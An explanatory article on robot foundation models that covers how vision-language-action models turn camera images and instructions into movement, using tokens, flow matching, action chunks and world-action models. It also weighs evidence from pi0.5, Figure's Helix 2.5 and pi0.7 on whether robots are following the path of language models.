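# Progress in robot foundation models, and why AI in the physical world gets less public attention than language models

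## What a robot foundation model is

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Developers train it on data covering many tasks and often many machines, then use it directly or adapt it to a particular job. It is a form of physical AI, also called embodied AI, which senses and acts in the world through a machine.

In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) trace the most common form of robot foundation model to RT-2, a 2023 model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, reviewed what autonomous robots can do and found that every leading company working on the hardest household and factory tasks now starts from a robot foundation model. Some companies build theirs from a model of images and text, others from a video generator or very large-scale simulation. All of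 them expect broad training to work better than starting from scratch on each task.

### The arm that repeats itself

Most robots at work today run on something much simpler than a foundation model. Epoch AI gives the example of an arm made by FANUC that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An engineer programs the path once, as a series of positions, and the controller plays it back. The great strength of such an arm is repeatability, which *Helping Robots Stay on Target* (Messina and Marvel, 2019) describes as the tip of the tool returning to the same pre-programmed location with a known and fairly small error.

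If the car frame shifts three centimetres to the left, the arm still goes to where the joint used to be. The torch then welds the wrong patch of metal, misses the metal entirely, or runs into the frame. Messina and Marvel warn that such misalignment makes the operation fail or damages the part or the robot. Nothing in the program measures where the frame is, so the robot makes the same mistake on the next cycle.

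Factories get round this by building fixtures, the clamps and jigs that hold each part in exactly the right place, or by adding a camera system that finds the part and adjusts the robot's path to match. Both work, but somebody has to foresee the variation and pay for the engineering. In slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schlenoff (2021) said that only a very small share of potential users benefit from robots, partly because of costly custom fixtures and lengthy programming for each new part. One of NIST's questions about a robot's "agility" is how well it responds when a tray not held by a fixture moves (NIST, 2022).

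### Clearing an unfamiliar table

Homes have no fixtures to hold objects in known positions. Suppose someone asks a robot to clear a kitchen table in a flat that appears nowhere in its training data. The table holds two plates, a half-full glass and a fork under a crumpled napkin. No engineer could have programmed the robot's path in advance, because nobody knew where the fork would be until supper ended.

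The robot runs a **policy**, a function that maps what the robot senses and the instruction it is given to its next actions. Here the inputs are the camera images, the words "clear the table" and the current positions of the robot's joints. The output is a short run of movement commands. The robot carries them out, the cameras take new images, and the policy runs again. If someone nudges a plate in the meantime, the next commands can adjust to its new position, which a stored path cannot do.

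Those commands have to suit an **embodiment**, a particular robot body with its joints, hands and sensors. One robot might have a two-fingered gripper on a wheeled base, another a pair of five-fingered hands. The numbers that close the gripper around a glass won't work for the hands, and the two robots' cameras are at different heights above the table. This is one reason robot learning stayed small for so long. Kadam and Parsa write that researchers used to develop a separate policy for each robot, task and environment, with datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than those used for language models.

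Policies learn largely from **demonstrations**, recordings of somebody doing the task. Usually that person controls the robot remotely, which is called **teleoperation**. For example, an operator might use the robot's arms to clear a table a few hundred times while a computer records the camera images and the operator's commands at each moment. Training then adjusts the network until it produces much the same commands when given the same images. Collecting the data is slow because each hour of it takes an hour of somebody's time.

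**Pretraining** is the broad first stage of training, before a model is adapted to a particular robot or task. The data may include demonstrations of other tasks on other robots, along with images and text from the web, from which the model can learn, for example, what a napkin looks like. **Fine-tuning** is further training on data for a particular task or robot. Kadam and Parsa list several systems that needed only about 50 demonstrations to adapt to a new task. Epoch AI reports that the Toyota Research Institute tested whether pretraining is worthwhile by comparing a fine-tuned pretrained model with policies trained for one task each. Over 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task policies on nearly all tasks.

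If the robot tries to clear the table with no training data from that place or for that task, the attempt is **zero-shot**. The flat may be new while the chore is familiar, or the training data may contain no table-clearing at all, which is a far harder test. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes. The model then tidied bedrooms in other homes, though Epoch AI notes that it often failed at the first try. The company's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a newer model folded laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry-folding data, so the combination of robot and task was new. Both results come from the company's own tests.

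When a zero-shot attempt succeeds, the robot has shown **transfer**, the use of learned skills on objects, places, tasks or embodiments absent from training. Epoch AI calls the lack of transfer the main bottleneck and advises readers not to assume a robot is capable of it unless a test explicitly shows it. One kind of transfer does not guarantee another. A robot that copes with an unfamiliar kitchen may still fail when the dishwasher is nearly full or the plates have dried food on them, and Epoch AI found that developers had not tested such variations.

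Even learned policies can fail, as the welding arm does, when objects are moved. Kadam and Parsa describe LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of a popular set of simulated tasks. Two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, scored above 90% on the original tasks but 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. π0.5 did better, but still scored only 38% on one group of tasks. Although these policies had cameras and ran in a loop, their scores suggest they had learned something close to a stored path.

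### Getting to the table, and what happens there

A robot needs three abilities to clear a table, and they have progressed at very different speeds. **Navigation** is finding the way from the hall to the kitchen. **Locomotion** is moving the body itself, whether by turning wheels or by walking without falling over. **Manipulation** is handling objects, such as gripping a glass, tilting a plate or picking up a fork.

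Navigation is well ahead of manipulation, and robots already do it for paying customers. This is mainly because navigation tolerates larger errors. Epoch AI points out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A robot crossing a room also has no contact forces to manage, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer to reality more reliably. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter completed 72 flights on Mars, where it had to fly autonomously because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Yet Epoch AI found no robot that had cleaned a whole kitchen.

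Moving on wheels across a flat floor is easy. Walking is harder because a controller has to keep the robot upright at every moment, but here too there has been striking progress. The Chinese company Unitree has shown a humanoid walking through snow at −47°C for several hours. Viewers can't tell from this whether the same robot could pick up a fork. Walking and handling objects at the same time is harder still. Kadam and Parsa explain that a humanoid's controller must keep the robot balanced while its legs, waist and arms all move together, and that good training data for this is scarce.

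### The body and what drives it

A robot's human shape is not evidence that it runs a capable model. A humanoid can lift a plate in three ways, which may look identical in a short video. It can be *scripted*, replaying a motion that an engineer prepared, so it reaches for the same spot whether or not a plate is there. It can be *teleoperated*, with a person elsewhere deciding how it moves. Or it can be *autonomous*, with a policy computing each movement from sensor data.

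The ISO standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and requires a robot to have some degree of it. It classes a teleoperated remote manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. On a strict reading, a humanoid with a person controlling every movement would also be a robotic device, even if it is advertised as a robot.

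People following the field can have trouble telling whether a person or a model is controlling a robot. Epoch AI reviewed footage of Neo, a household humanoid from the company 1X, watering plants and judged that the demonstration did not appear to be autonomous. The robot's movement may not settle the question. SONIC, a system that coordinates a humanoid's whole body, accepts commands from either a person in a virtual-reality headset or a robot foundation model. SONIC produces the gait and balance in both cases, so they may not show which one is giving the commands.

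Some robots combine autonomy with human control. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have run eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, but that many unusual cases needed teleoperation. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm, works autonomously and calls for human help with the rare item it cannot handle. To judge a demonstration, a viewer therefore needs to know what controlled the robot's movements and how often a person stepped in.

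Separating the body from the model also helps show which one limits robots. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview on the investment firm Sequoia Capital's site, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence argues that intelligence has always been the bottleneck, because robots of more than a decade ago could already clean an entire house if a person teleoperated them. His company sells the intelligence, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is good within limits. If a person can do a chore through the robot's cameras and grippers, that hardware is good enough for that chore. This leaves open whether it is good enough for every chore, whether the batteries last long enough, and whether the robot is affordable.

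### Moravec's paradox

Clearing a table is still hard for robots, although software has long played superb chess. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled the shock of the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford first attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned performed about as well as first-year university students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely, doing worse than a six-month-old baby. Two decades later, little had changed. Carnegie Mellon had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves, and the only machines available for moving ordinary chess pieces were complicated and unreliable.

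Moravec concluded that, in an absolute sense, "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". He thought evolution explains why people assume the opposite. Their ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Because everyone has these skills, nobody admires them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not especially good at it, but they had no competition until computers arrived. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

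The evolutionary story explains the gap after the fact and does not show that the gap must last. Moravec expected it to close. He thought a billion calculations per second would be enough for a first generation of "universal robots", due between 2000 and 2010, some of which would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. Ordinary computers passed that speed long ago, but Epoch AI could find no robot, apart from specialised kitchen appliances, that had made a pasta dish or a salad, so robots evidently lacked more than raw computing speed.

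His other warning has held up better. He had watched one fashionable method after another, including neural networks, produce a few simple showcase demonstrations and then stall on real problems. In a December 2025 post, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, Physical Intelligence announced that fine-tuning had let it "solve" a series of very difficult manipulation tasks, including turning a key in a lock. Epoch AI puts the average reliability across those tasks at around 52%, and found no evidence that the robot could open any lock other than the ones in the demonstrations. Neural networks have improved greatly since 1991, and 52% on such tasks may be an early stage of rapid progress, or it may be another showcase result that doesn't carry over to real problems.

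### Three views of what comes next

One view is that robots are following the path of language models, and that broad pretraining on ever more data will produce machines that people can ask to do any task, which is Physical Intelligence's stated long-term goal. Another is that useful general-purpose robots are still far off, because their skill at handling objects is too unreliable and too closely tied to the settings where they learned it. A third is that general-purpose AI models will come to control robots, much as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Hydrogen move robot arms by planning the task and writing the control code. Google introduced the two models for robotics in October and November 2026.

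The three differ on whether robot skill grows with data and computing power as language models' skill has, whether that skill carries over to places and tasks that are new to the robot, and how much of the work needs a model trained on robot movement.

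## How the models turn images and instructions into movement

Most current robot foundation models are **vision-language-action models** (VLAs). Developers build a VLA by extending a model pretrained on images and text so that it outputs robot actions. Physical Intelligence's π0 is a good example of the cycle of sensing and moving because the company published how long each stage takes.

### One cycle, from camera to motor

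Suppose π0 is controlling a two-armed robot and the instruction is "clear the table". The model receives the instruction, two or three camera images and the robot's joint angles (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*). Image encoders turn the images into lists of numbers in the same format as the words. PaliGemma, a model with 3 billion parameters that Google pretrained on web images and text, then processes the images and words together. A network of 300 million parameters, called the "action expert", computes the movements from PaliGemma's internal results and the joint angles.

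On a consumer graphics card, encoding three images took 14 milliseconds, processing them with the instruction took 32, and computing the movements took 27. The total was 73 milliseconds, plus 13 if the computer was not on the robot and connected to it over Wi-Fi.

The model outputs a block of 50 actions. Each action is a set of target values, such as where the gripper should be and how far it should open. A separate controller drives the motors towards each target in turn. The robot carries out the first 25 actions in half a second, and then the model runs again on new images.

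Other VLAs follow much the same cycle. They differ most in how the network represents movement, which Kadam and Parsa call the most actively explored part of VLA design.

### Actions as words

Language models write text one **token** at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The simplest way to make such a model produce movement is to represent movements as tokens too. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind did this in *RT-2*. They described each action with eight numbers. Three give the distance the gripper should move along each axis, three give its rotation, one sets how far it opens, and one signals that the task is finished. The first seven are continuous, so they divided each one's range into 256 equal bins and used the bin's number as a token. One of their two base models already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. In the other,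 they reassigned the 256 least-used tokens to the bins.

The rounding does little harm. If the gripper can move up to 10 cm either way in one step, the range is 20 cm, and each of the 256 bins is about 0.8 mm wide. A robot that aims for the middle of the bin is therefore off by at most 0.4 mm, which is accurate enough to pick up a plate. A larger range makes the bins wider, reaching nearly 4 mm for a range of one metre.

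This method is attractive because it adds no new parts to the model. RT-2 could train on robot demonstrations and questions about web images at the same time, with the same network and kind of output. Brohan and colleagues found that policies trained on this mixture generalised better than those trained on robot data alone.

Generating actions as tokens is slow because each token depends on the ones before it. The model has to run once for every token, and each action takes several tokens. RT-2's largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cluster of Google's AI chips in the cloud and produced one to three actions a second. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five a second.

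Delicate work needs far more than that. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) compared how many tokens RT-2's bins and their own compressed encoding, also called FAST, needed for one second of movement in four sets of robot data.

| Data | Actions per second | Tokens with bins | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2, one arm | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID, one arm | 15 | 105 | 29 |
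| Clearing a table, one arm | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding a shirt, two arms | 50 | 700 | 53 |

Bins also make training harder. When a robot records 50 actions a second, each is almost identical to the last, so a network can predict the next token quite well just by copying the previous one. Pertsch and colleagues showed this with a toy problem in which a small network had to draw a smooth curve through four points. The network did well when each curve was described with 25 values. As they sampled the same curves more finely, up to 800 values, the error rose steeply, until the network just repeated its first value. The curves were no harder than before, so the encoding must have caused the errors. On real robots, policies trained with bins made no progress on clearing a table or folding a T-shirt.

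FAST avoids this by compressing a second of movement before the network learns it. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG images also use, to describe the movement as a sum of waves. Slow waves capture the overall shape, and most of the fast ones are so small that they round to zero. FAST then merges common combinations into single tokens. In tests by a team mostly from Physical Intelligence itself, a version of π0 that outputs these tokens matched the original and took a fifth of the computing time to train.

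It was still slow to run, taking about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, compared with less than 100 for the original. *OAT* (2026) points out that some sequences of FAST tokens don't correspond to any valid movement, which can leave the robot without a usable command. Several newer encodings, which *ActionPiece* (2026) reviews, learn their compression from robot data instead of using fixed waves.

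### Flow matching

The original π0 doesn't use tokens for its actions. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over ten passes, much as image generators refine random noise into a picture. Kadam and Parsa describe this method, called **flow matching**, as the current default in leading systems.

Training works as follows. Take an action A from a demonstration and some random noise ε, and mix them:

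noised action = τA + (1 − τ)ε

As τ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from pure noise, ε, to the demonstrated action, A. Its velocity, the change per unit of τ, is A − ε. The network receives the mixture, τ, the images, the instruction and the joint angles. Training adjusts the network to bring its output as close as possible to that velocity.

Black and colleagues print the velocity with the opposite sign, as ε − A. This appears to be a slip, because they generate actions by starting from noise and adding the network's output, and adding ε − A would move the result away from the demonstrated action. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, by Lin, Arora and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute, mixes action and noise in the same way and gives the velocity as A − ε.

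For example, suppose the network has to decide how far the gripper moves sideways, on a scale from −1 to 1. The demonstrated value is 0.8 and the random starting value is −0.4, so the velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. π0 takes ten steps of size 0.1, so each step adds 0.12. The value rises from −0.4 to −0.28 after one step, 0.2 after five and 0.8 after ten. With the printed sign, it would have ended up at −1.6.

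In real use there is no demonstrated action to aim for, so the network estimates the velocity again at each step from the images and the current value, and the path can bend. This is useful when there is more than one good way to move. For example, half of the demonstrators might go round a glass in the gripper's way on the left (−0.8) and half on the right (0.8). A network trained to give the single value with the smallest average squared error would output 0 and drive the gripper into the glass. With flow matching, a negative starting value ends up near −0.8 and a positive one near 0.8, so the robot passes on one side or the other.

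Black and colleagues concentrate training on the noisy end of the path, where the mixture contains almost no information about the right action. The network has to work out the action from the images and the instruction, which the researchers consider the hard part of the problem.

The method is fast because π0 refines all 50 actions at once and processes the images once per block, while only the small action expert runs ten times. The version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens has to run its 2-billion-parameter language model once for each of 30 to 60 tokens.

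Flow matching has drawbacks too. When Pertsch and colleagues tested π0 in unfamiliar settings, the flow-matching version often failed to follow instructions, while the version with tokens followed them more closely. Kadam and Parsa add that attaching an untrained action expert can damage what the original model learned from images and text. One remedy is to block the action expert's training signal from reaching the original model and train that model on action tokens instead. But tokens may not help much as extra training material in general. Lin and colleagues compared 89 policies and found no statistically significant benefit from also training flow-matching policies to predict action tokens.

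A robot with a narrow job may not need even flow matching. OpenVLA-OFT, which Kadam and Parsa describe, outputs a whole block of actions directly in one pass. This made it 26 times faster than the original OpenVLA, which uses bins. The average score on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that LIBERO-PRO modifies, rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. The developers changed several things at once, so the increase is not due only to how the model outputs actions.

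### What a robot misses during a chunk

An **action chunk** is a block of future actions that a model predicts at once. Chunks give a large model time to compute and make movement smoother and more accurate. When a policy chooses one action at a time, a small error can put the robot in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the next error is likely to be larger. Chunks reduce the number of separate decisions, so there are fewer chances for this to happen.

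π0's chunk of 50 actions covers one second on robots that run at 50 actions a second. The robot executes half of the chunk, discards the rest and asks for a new one. On arms that run at 20 actions a second, it executes 16 actions, which takes 0.8 seconds. During that time the robot moves "open-loop", so new camera images have no effect on what it does.

If someone nudges a plate just after the cameras take their pictures, the gripper keeps heading for the plate's old position for up to half a second. The model then needs another 73 milliseconds to compute a correction. A glass knocked off a 75 cm table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so it can fall and land within one chunk. Without a separate safety system, the robot would be just as slow to respond to a child's hand reaching across the table.

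Developers can shorten the delay by executing fewer actions from each chunk. In an example in *VLALagBench* (2026), a robot predicts ten actions and executes five. But the model then has to run more often, and the robot may pause or jerk at each switch to a new chunk. It pauses if it waits for the model to compute. If it keeps moving in the meantime, it may jerk because the new chunk follows a different plan, such as going round the other side of the glass.

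Kadam and Parsa describe a fix called real-time chunking, in which the model starts generating the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. The robot will carry out some of the current chunk's actions before the new chunk is ready, so the model keeps those actions fixed and generates the rest to follow smoothly from them. This removes the pauses and most of the jerks, and it works on existing flow-matching policies without retraining. The robot still can't react instantly, because the fixed actions are based on old images.

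### A slow model and a fast one

Some developers split the work between two networks that run at different speeds. This suits the job because the objects on a table and the task change slowly, while the robot's fingers need new commands many times a second. Kadam and Parsa give the example of GR00T N1, NVIDIA's 2025 model for humanoid robots. A vision-language model interprets the images and the instruction ten times a second and passes its results to a smaller action module, which uses a form of flow matching to produce 120 commands a second. NVIDIA trained the two parts together, so the slower one learned to produce information that the faster one can use.

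A model that computes several actions at once can issue commands faster than it reacts to new observations. GR00T N1 takes about 64 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 16 actions, so most of its 120 commands a second are the remaining actions from a chunk it has already computed. Google's Gemini Robotics, which runs a large model in the cloud and a smaller decoder on the robot, issues 50 commands a second, but about 250 milliseconds pass between an observation and the resulting action.

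The two halves of GR00T N1 exchange lists of numbers that people can't interpret. Other systems have an intermediate step that people can read. In Hi Robot, a high-level model writes short instructions in plain language, which a version of π0 carries out, and a user can interrupt with a correction. Readable instructions make it much easier to find out what went wrong. If the robot picks up the napkin when it should have taken the fork, its developers can check whether the high-level model chose the wrong object or π0 failed to follow a correct instruction. But a phrase like "pick up the fork" leaves out a lot, such as the angle of the grip, so π0 has to work out those details.

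### World-action models

A VLA learns from the web what a glass looks like and what people call it. It learns little from captions about what happens when a half-full glass tips over, so for that it depends mostly on scarce robot demonstrations. Video contains plenty of this information, showing liquids spilling, cloth folding and objects falling, and nobody has to record a robot's commands to make it.

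This is the argument for **world-action models**, policies that predict how the scene will change as well as which actions to take. Most of them start from a model pretrained to generate video. An early system, UniPi, generated a video of the task being done, and a second network worked out which actions would lead from each frame to the next. Newer models such as DreamZero predict the video and the actions together. After each chunk of actions, DreamZero replaces the frames it predicted with those the cameras recorded, so that its errors don't build up. Kadam and Parsa note that a weakness of world-action models is that video models are worse than vision-language models at following and reasoning about language.

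Generating video also takes a lot of time and memory. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (Dao, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026) reports that DreamZero needs three seconds for each decision on an H100, a data-centre chip, and 46 gigabytes of memory. π0.5, a VLA, takes 65 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Kadam and Parsa report that DreamZero makes about seven decisions a second after heavy optimisation. Different hardware or settings may explain the gap, but even that is roughly half the speed of π0.5.

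A robot may not need to predict the full video. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) describes a version of π0.5 that predicts a compressed summary of the future, leaving out details like texture and background. This added only about 70 milliseconds, and the model ran about 19 times faster than Motus, a world-action model with a similar score on LIBERO. Success on LIBERO rose only from 96.9% to 97.4%, and the extra 0.9 billion parameters could account for some of that gain.

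*World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (2026) compared three models in a cup-stacking test on a real robot, using the same chunk length and number of refinement steps for each. The fastest was the developers' own WLA-0, which also learns to predict the future, followed by π0.5. Motus was the slowest and took over a minute. A model can therefore learn from prediction without being slow, at least on its developers' own test.

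It is not yet clear whether world-action models control robots better than VLAs. According to Kadam and Parsa, DreamZero's developers report more than twice the average task progress of leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places. But comparisons like this one usually involve models that also differ in size, training data and much else. *WLA³* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the amount of training data can matter. Its policy, which draws on a world model, succeeded in 81.9% of attempts on six real tasks when one stage of training used 20,000 hours of data, but in only 57.6% when that stage used 5,000 hours. π0.5 succeeded in 66.2%, so the amount of data alone was enough to change which model did better.

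Dao and colleagues ran a more careful experiment, although it tests only part of the idea. They trained the same small VLA (0.8 billion parameters) in two ways. One version had ordinary training. For the other, they ran a world model called Cosmos 3 over the training images beforehand, and also trained the VLA to represent those images in a similar way. They then discarded the world model, so the two finished policies had the same size and speed and differed only in the extra training.

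They evaluated each policy four times, using two random seeds on each of two graphics cards. On LIBERO, average success rose from 95.3% to 97.9%, well beyond the variation between runs. On a harder set of 24 simulated tasks for a humanoid, it rose from 48.2% to 50.5%, but scores there varied by about two points from run to run, so that gain could easily be due to chance.

Neither version was a world-action model, so the experiment can't show whether it is worthwhile for a robot to predict the future while it works. The researchers also used only the part of Cosmos 3 that interprets images, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, and left out the part that generates video, so perhaps any larger model would have been just as good a teacher. They report that the gain persisted with other teachers, including a world-action model built on a video generator, which makes that explanation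 less likely. Learning from a world model seems to help a little, but the benefit of running one inside the robot's control loop is still unproven.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

All of these models learn mainly by imitation, but skilled operators rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from one. Black and colleagues addressed this by pretraining π0 on a broad mixture of data, including lower-quality demonstrations with errors and corrections, and then fine-tuning it on cleaner examples. Training data can also come from the robot's own failures, which show the mistakes its particular policy tends to make.

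Physical Intelligence used them for π\*0.6, a model from November 2025. Its training method, RECAP, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from how well its actions turn out. Kadam and Parsa describe the data as a mix of demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and occasions when an expert took over. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the current situation how well an attempt will go. RECAP uses these predictions to estimate each action's **advantage**, how much better or worse the action turned out than expected.

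Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and, judging by past attempts, has a 60% chance of finishing. If it gets a firm hold of both sleeves and the estimate rises to 80%, that action has a positive advantage. If it drops a sleeve and the estimate falls to 40%, the advantage is negative. The policy trains on both actions, each labeled good or bad. When the robot is later put to work, the policy receives the "good" label as an input, so that it produces the better kind of action. Failed attempts are therefore useful for training, whereas plain imitation would teach the robot to copy the mistakes in them.

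Physical Intelligence applied RECAP to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, the company reports, the method more than doubled the amount of work the robot finished in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These are large gains for a robot that has to do the same job all day, but they are relative, and a robot that used to fail in one attempt out of five would still fail in one out of ten. The robot had also practised all three tasks, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would cope with a new one.

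RECAP learns offline, from attempts the robot has already recorded, so a robot that drops a sleeve does not get better at folding during that attempt. Gathering the data takes time on real robots and some expert help, but the robot collects some of it on its own, whereas in teleoperation a person controls the robot throughout.

HAF, a 2026 method for humanoids that Kadam and Parsa also cover, changes much less. It first adapts a flow-matching VLA to the humanoid's body. It then keeps the model's weights fixed and uses reinforcement learning only to choose better starting noise. In the glass example, where a negative starting value sends the gripper left and a positive one sends it right, the robot could learn to start with a positive value if going right worked more often.

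## The view that robots are following the path of language models

Until about 2020, a developer who wanted a language model to do a particular job usually had to fine-tune it for that job. For example, a developer might fine-tune one copy of BERT, which Google released in 2018, to sort customer complaints and another to pick out names in contracts. Today a single model can do both jobs, and many others, from a typed request. Some of the best-known people in robotics think robots are now going through the same change.

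Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was just around the corner, and a year later he said it had arrived. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues more specifically that robots' abilities have begun to grow faster than the amount of data used to train them. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, he says this is something "we've seen in other domains, like language and vision". *π0.7*, a paper by Levine, his co-founder Chelsea Finn and others, argues that general abilities emerge from training on large and varied data.

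Part of the reasoning behind this is that if every task needs its own policy, the hundredth task takes about as much work as the first, because somebody has to record new demonstrations and train again. With a broad model, data for one task can help with others, especially if skills combine. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a language model that can translate English into French and write in the data format JSON, and so can produce a French translation in JSON. If a robot could combine skills as freely, learning 20 actions and 50 objects would let it attempt up to 1,000 pairings.

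### The first steps

Google's RT-1 (2022) tested whether one network could learn hundreds of tasks. It trained on about 130,000 demonstrations and carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of new ones. RT-2 tested whether knowledge from the web would help, and in unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for RT-1. Open X-Embodiment (2023) pooled data from 22 kinds of robot to test whether one robot's experience helps another. A version of RT-1 trained on the pool did about 50% better, on average, than the methods laboratories had developed for their own robots. π0 then applied broad pretraining to delicate jobs such as folding laundry, though it needed fine-tuning for the hardest ones.

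These results favoured broad training, but the robots mostly worked in places much like those where they had trained. Later tests used new homes, robot bodies and tasks.

### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested two-armed robots on wheels in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The researchers averaged ten trials for each task in each home and gave partial credit, so a robot that moved half the dishes scored about 50%. The paper reports that the robots succeeded consistently at jobs that mostly took two to five minutes.

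A second experiment, in mock kitchens and bedrooms, better shows where the skill came from. π0.5 had trained on robot data from 104 places, none of them the test rooms, yet it did about as well as a version trained on data from the test rooms. For these chores, enough variety made up for having no local data. But performance fell sharply when the researchers left out the rest of the training mixture. A model trained only on data from the test rooms also did significantly worse than π0.5.

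The rest of the mixture was most of what π0.5 learned from. Only about 400 hours of data came from wheeled robots doing chores in homes, and 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from elsewhere. Some came from robots that stood in one place in other people's homes, some from various robots in laboratories, and some from the web. To find out what each source contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time and told the robot to pick up a named object and put it away. Physical Intelligence published these scores:

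| Training data | Put away a familiar kind of object | Chose the right object, unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 80% |
| Without other robots in laboratories | 67% | 67% |
| Without fixed robots in other homes | 57% | 33% |

Web data made almost no difference with familiar kinds of object but clearly helped with unfamiliar ones, as you'd expect if it mainly teaches the model what things look like and what people call them. Data from other robots helped with both. The numbers are not very precise, though. The full model chose the right object more often with unfamiliar kinds (94%) than with familiar ones (86%), so either the two sets of objects weren't equally hard or there were too few trials to tell the two rates apart.

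Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids, ran a larger and stricter test in September 2026 with a model called Helix 2.5. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed, using the furniture that was already there. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) sets out Figure's rules:

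- Tidying meant putting 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute for each toy.
- A folded towel had to have its four corners within about an inch of each other, and the robot had three minutes to fold it.
- To make a bed, the robot had to get the pillows and both top corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the fabric smooth.

Attempts earned no partial credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. For each chore, Figure used the same version of the model in all 30 homes.

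Figure reports that Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, an article by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Figure pretrained the model on Index, a collection of videos that people record of their everyday activities with a phone app or wearable cameras. The company says that more than 86,000 people take part each week and that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, which would be roughly 50,000 hours a day. By comparison, π0.5 had only about 400 hours of data from robots like the ones in its tests, though an hour of Index video isn't equivalent to an hour of teleoperation because the videos contain no robot commands.

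To measure what Index contributed, Figure trained a second policy on the same task data, with the same architecture and settings, but started it from random weights. Infobae reports that this policy succeeded in 9% of attempts in blind evaluations. Леви gives 8.3%, which would not round to 9%, but either figure is far below the success rate of the policy that started from Index. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are company figures that nobody has independently peer-reviewed.

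If these results hold up, they are good evidence that broad pretraining helps a robot cope with new homes and objects, but they don't show that it can do new chores. Figure had fine-tuned the model for each of the three chores on data from other places, so "zero-shot" here means only that the homes and the objects in them were new. The comparison policy was also weak, since it had no pretraining at all. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model, and comparing Index with a policy that started the same way would have shown whether Index does better than the usual approach.

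A robot that scores 56% on a whole task can also be quite good at each step. If it had a 96% chance of putting away each toy, independent of the others, it would clear a room of 14 toys in 0.96¹⁴, or about 56%, of attempts. This is encouraging for the engineers but less useful to the owner, who would still find at least one toy on the floor after about 44% of attempts.

### A familiar job on a different body

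Text is the same whatever computer a language model runs on, but robot data depends on the body that produced it. The comparison with language models would be much weaker if skills stayed tied to one machine. π0.7 folded laundry with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, without any laundry data from that robot. The arms are longer and much heavier than the lightweight ones that produced most of Physical Intelligence's folding data.

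The company compared the model with ten of its most experienced operators. They had averaged 375 hours of teleoperation on various robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without practice.

| | Success rate | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert operators, first attempts on this robot | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |

(Thirty attempts can't give exactly 80.6% if each one simply passes or fails, because 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to matter.)

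π0.7 also changed its technique. Operators of the lighter arms tend to tilt the gripper and pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, the policy instead came straight down on the cloth, which suits how those arms are mounted. So it was doing more than replaying the recorded movements on a different machine.

π0.7 had help from a second model, which generates pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. π0.7 receives these pictures, called **subgoal images**, along with the instruction. A picture of a half-folded shirt in the new robot's grippers conveys details that would be hard to put into words, and the researchers found that the pictures improved folding considerably.

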